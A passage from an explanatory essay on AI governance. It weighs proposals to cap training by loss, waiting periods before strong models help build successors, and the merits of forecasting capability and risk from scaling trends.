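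Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Loss may well reach that range on a predictable schedule. Predicting abilities from loss is less reliable, because nobody has said which abilities to expect or measured how they depend on loss. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be.

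Comparing companies' models by loss is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a document, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

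A more serious problem is that abilities can improve while loss stays fixed. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that when base-model loss is held constant, the general capabilities of open-weight reasoning models rise 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. That is uncertain, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into the later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, which is more defensible than making it the only limit.

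Other proposals rely less on a particular scaling law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their plan as requiring safeguards before each step up in capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

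Waiting before using a new model for AI research lets the developer replace some extrapolation with observation. If people used the model for other work a million times a day, 90 days would provide 90 million uses. Finding no failures among them would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 30 million with 95 per cent confidence, but only if the developer can recognise failures and the early uses resemble later ones. The model could also behave differently when it starts doing AI research.

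### Arguments for and against extrapolating risk

The best argument for extrapolation is that safeguards take time to build. If a developer waits until a dangerous ability appears in a finished model, it may need months to secure the model, and its own staff may already be using it during that time. Planning only for today's abilities is also a forecast, because it assumes that the next model will be much the same. For rare failures, a statistical forecast is often the only estimate available. Even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can show that a failure that never appeared in 1,000 tests is likely to occur in a billion uses.

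The main argument against forecasting risk from scaling trends is that the successful long-range forecasts predicted loss, not capabilities or behavior. No comparable record exists for alignment, and the quantity developers measure can rise while the one they want falls. A forecast can also create false confidence. If a company under competitive pressure concludes from a trend that its next model will be safe, it has a reason to test less, just when a break in the trend would do the most harm.

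This objection is much stronger against using a trend to remove precautions than against using one to add them. The next round of tests can correct a false alarm, but if a developer skips those tests because a forecast wrongly predicted safety, the error may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. Extrapolation is therefore useful for deciding which abilities to test for and how early to prepare, but deciding whether to release a model requires measurements of that model.
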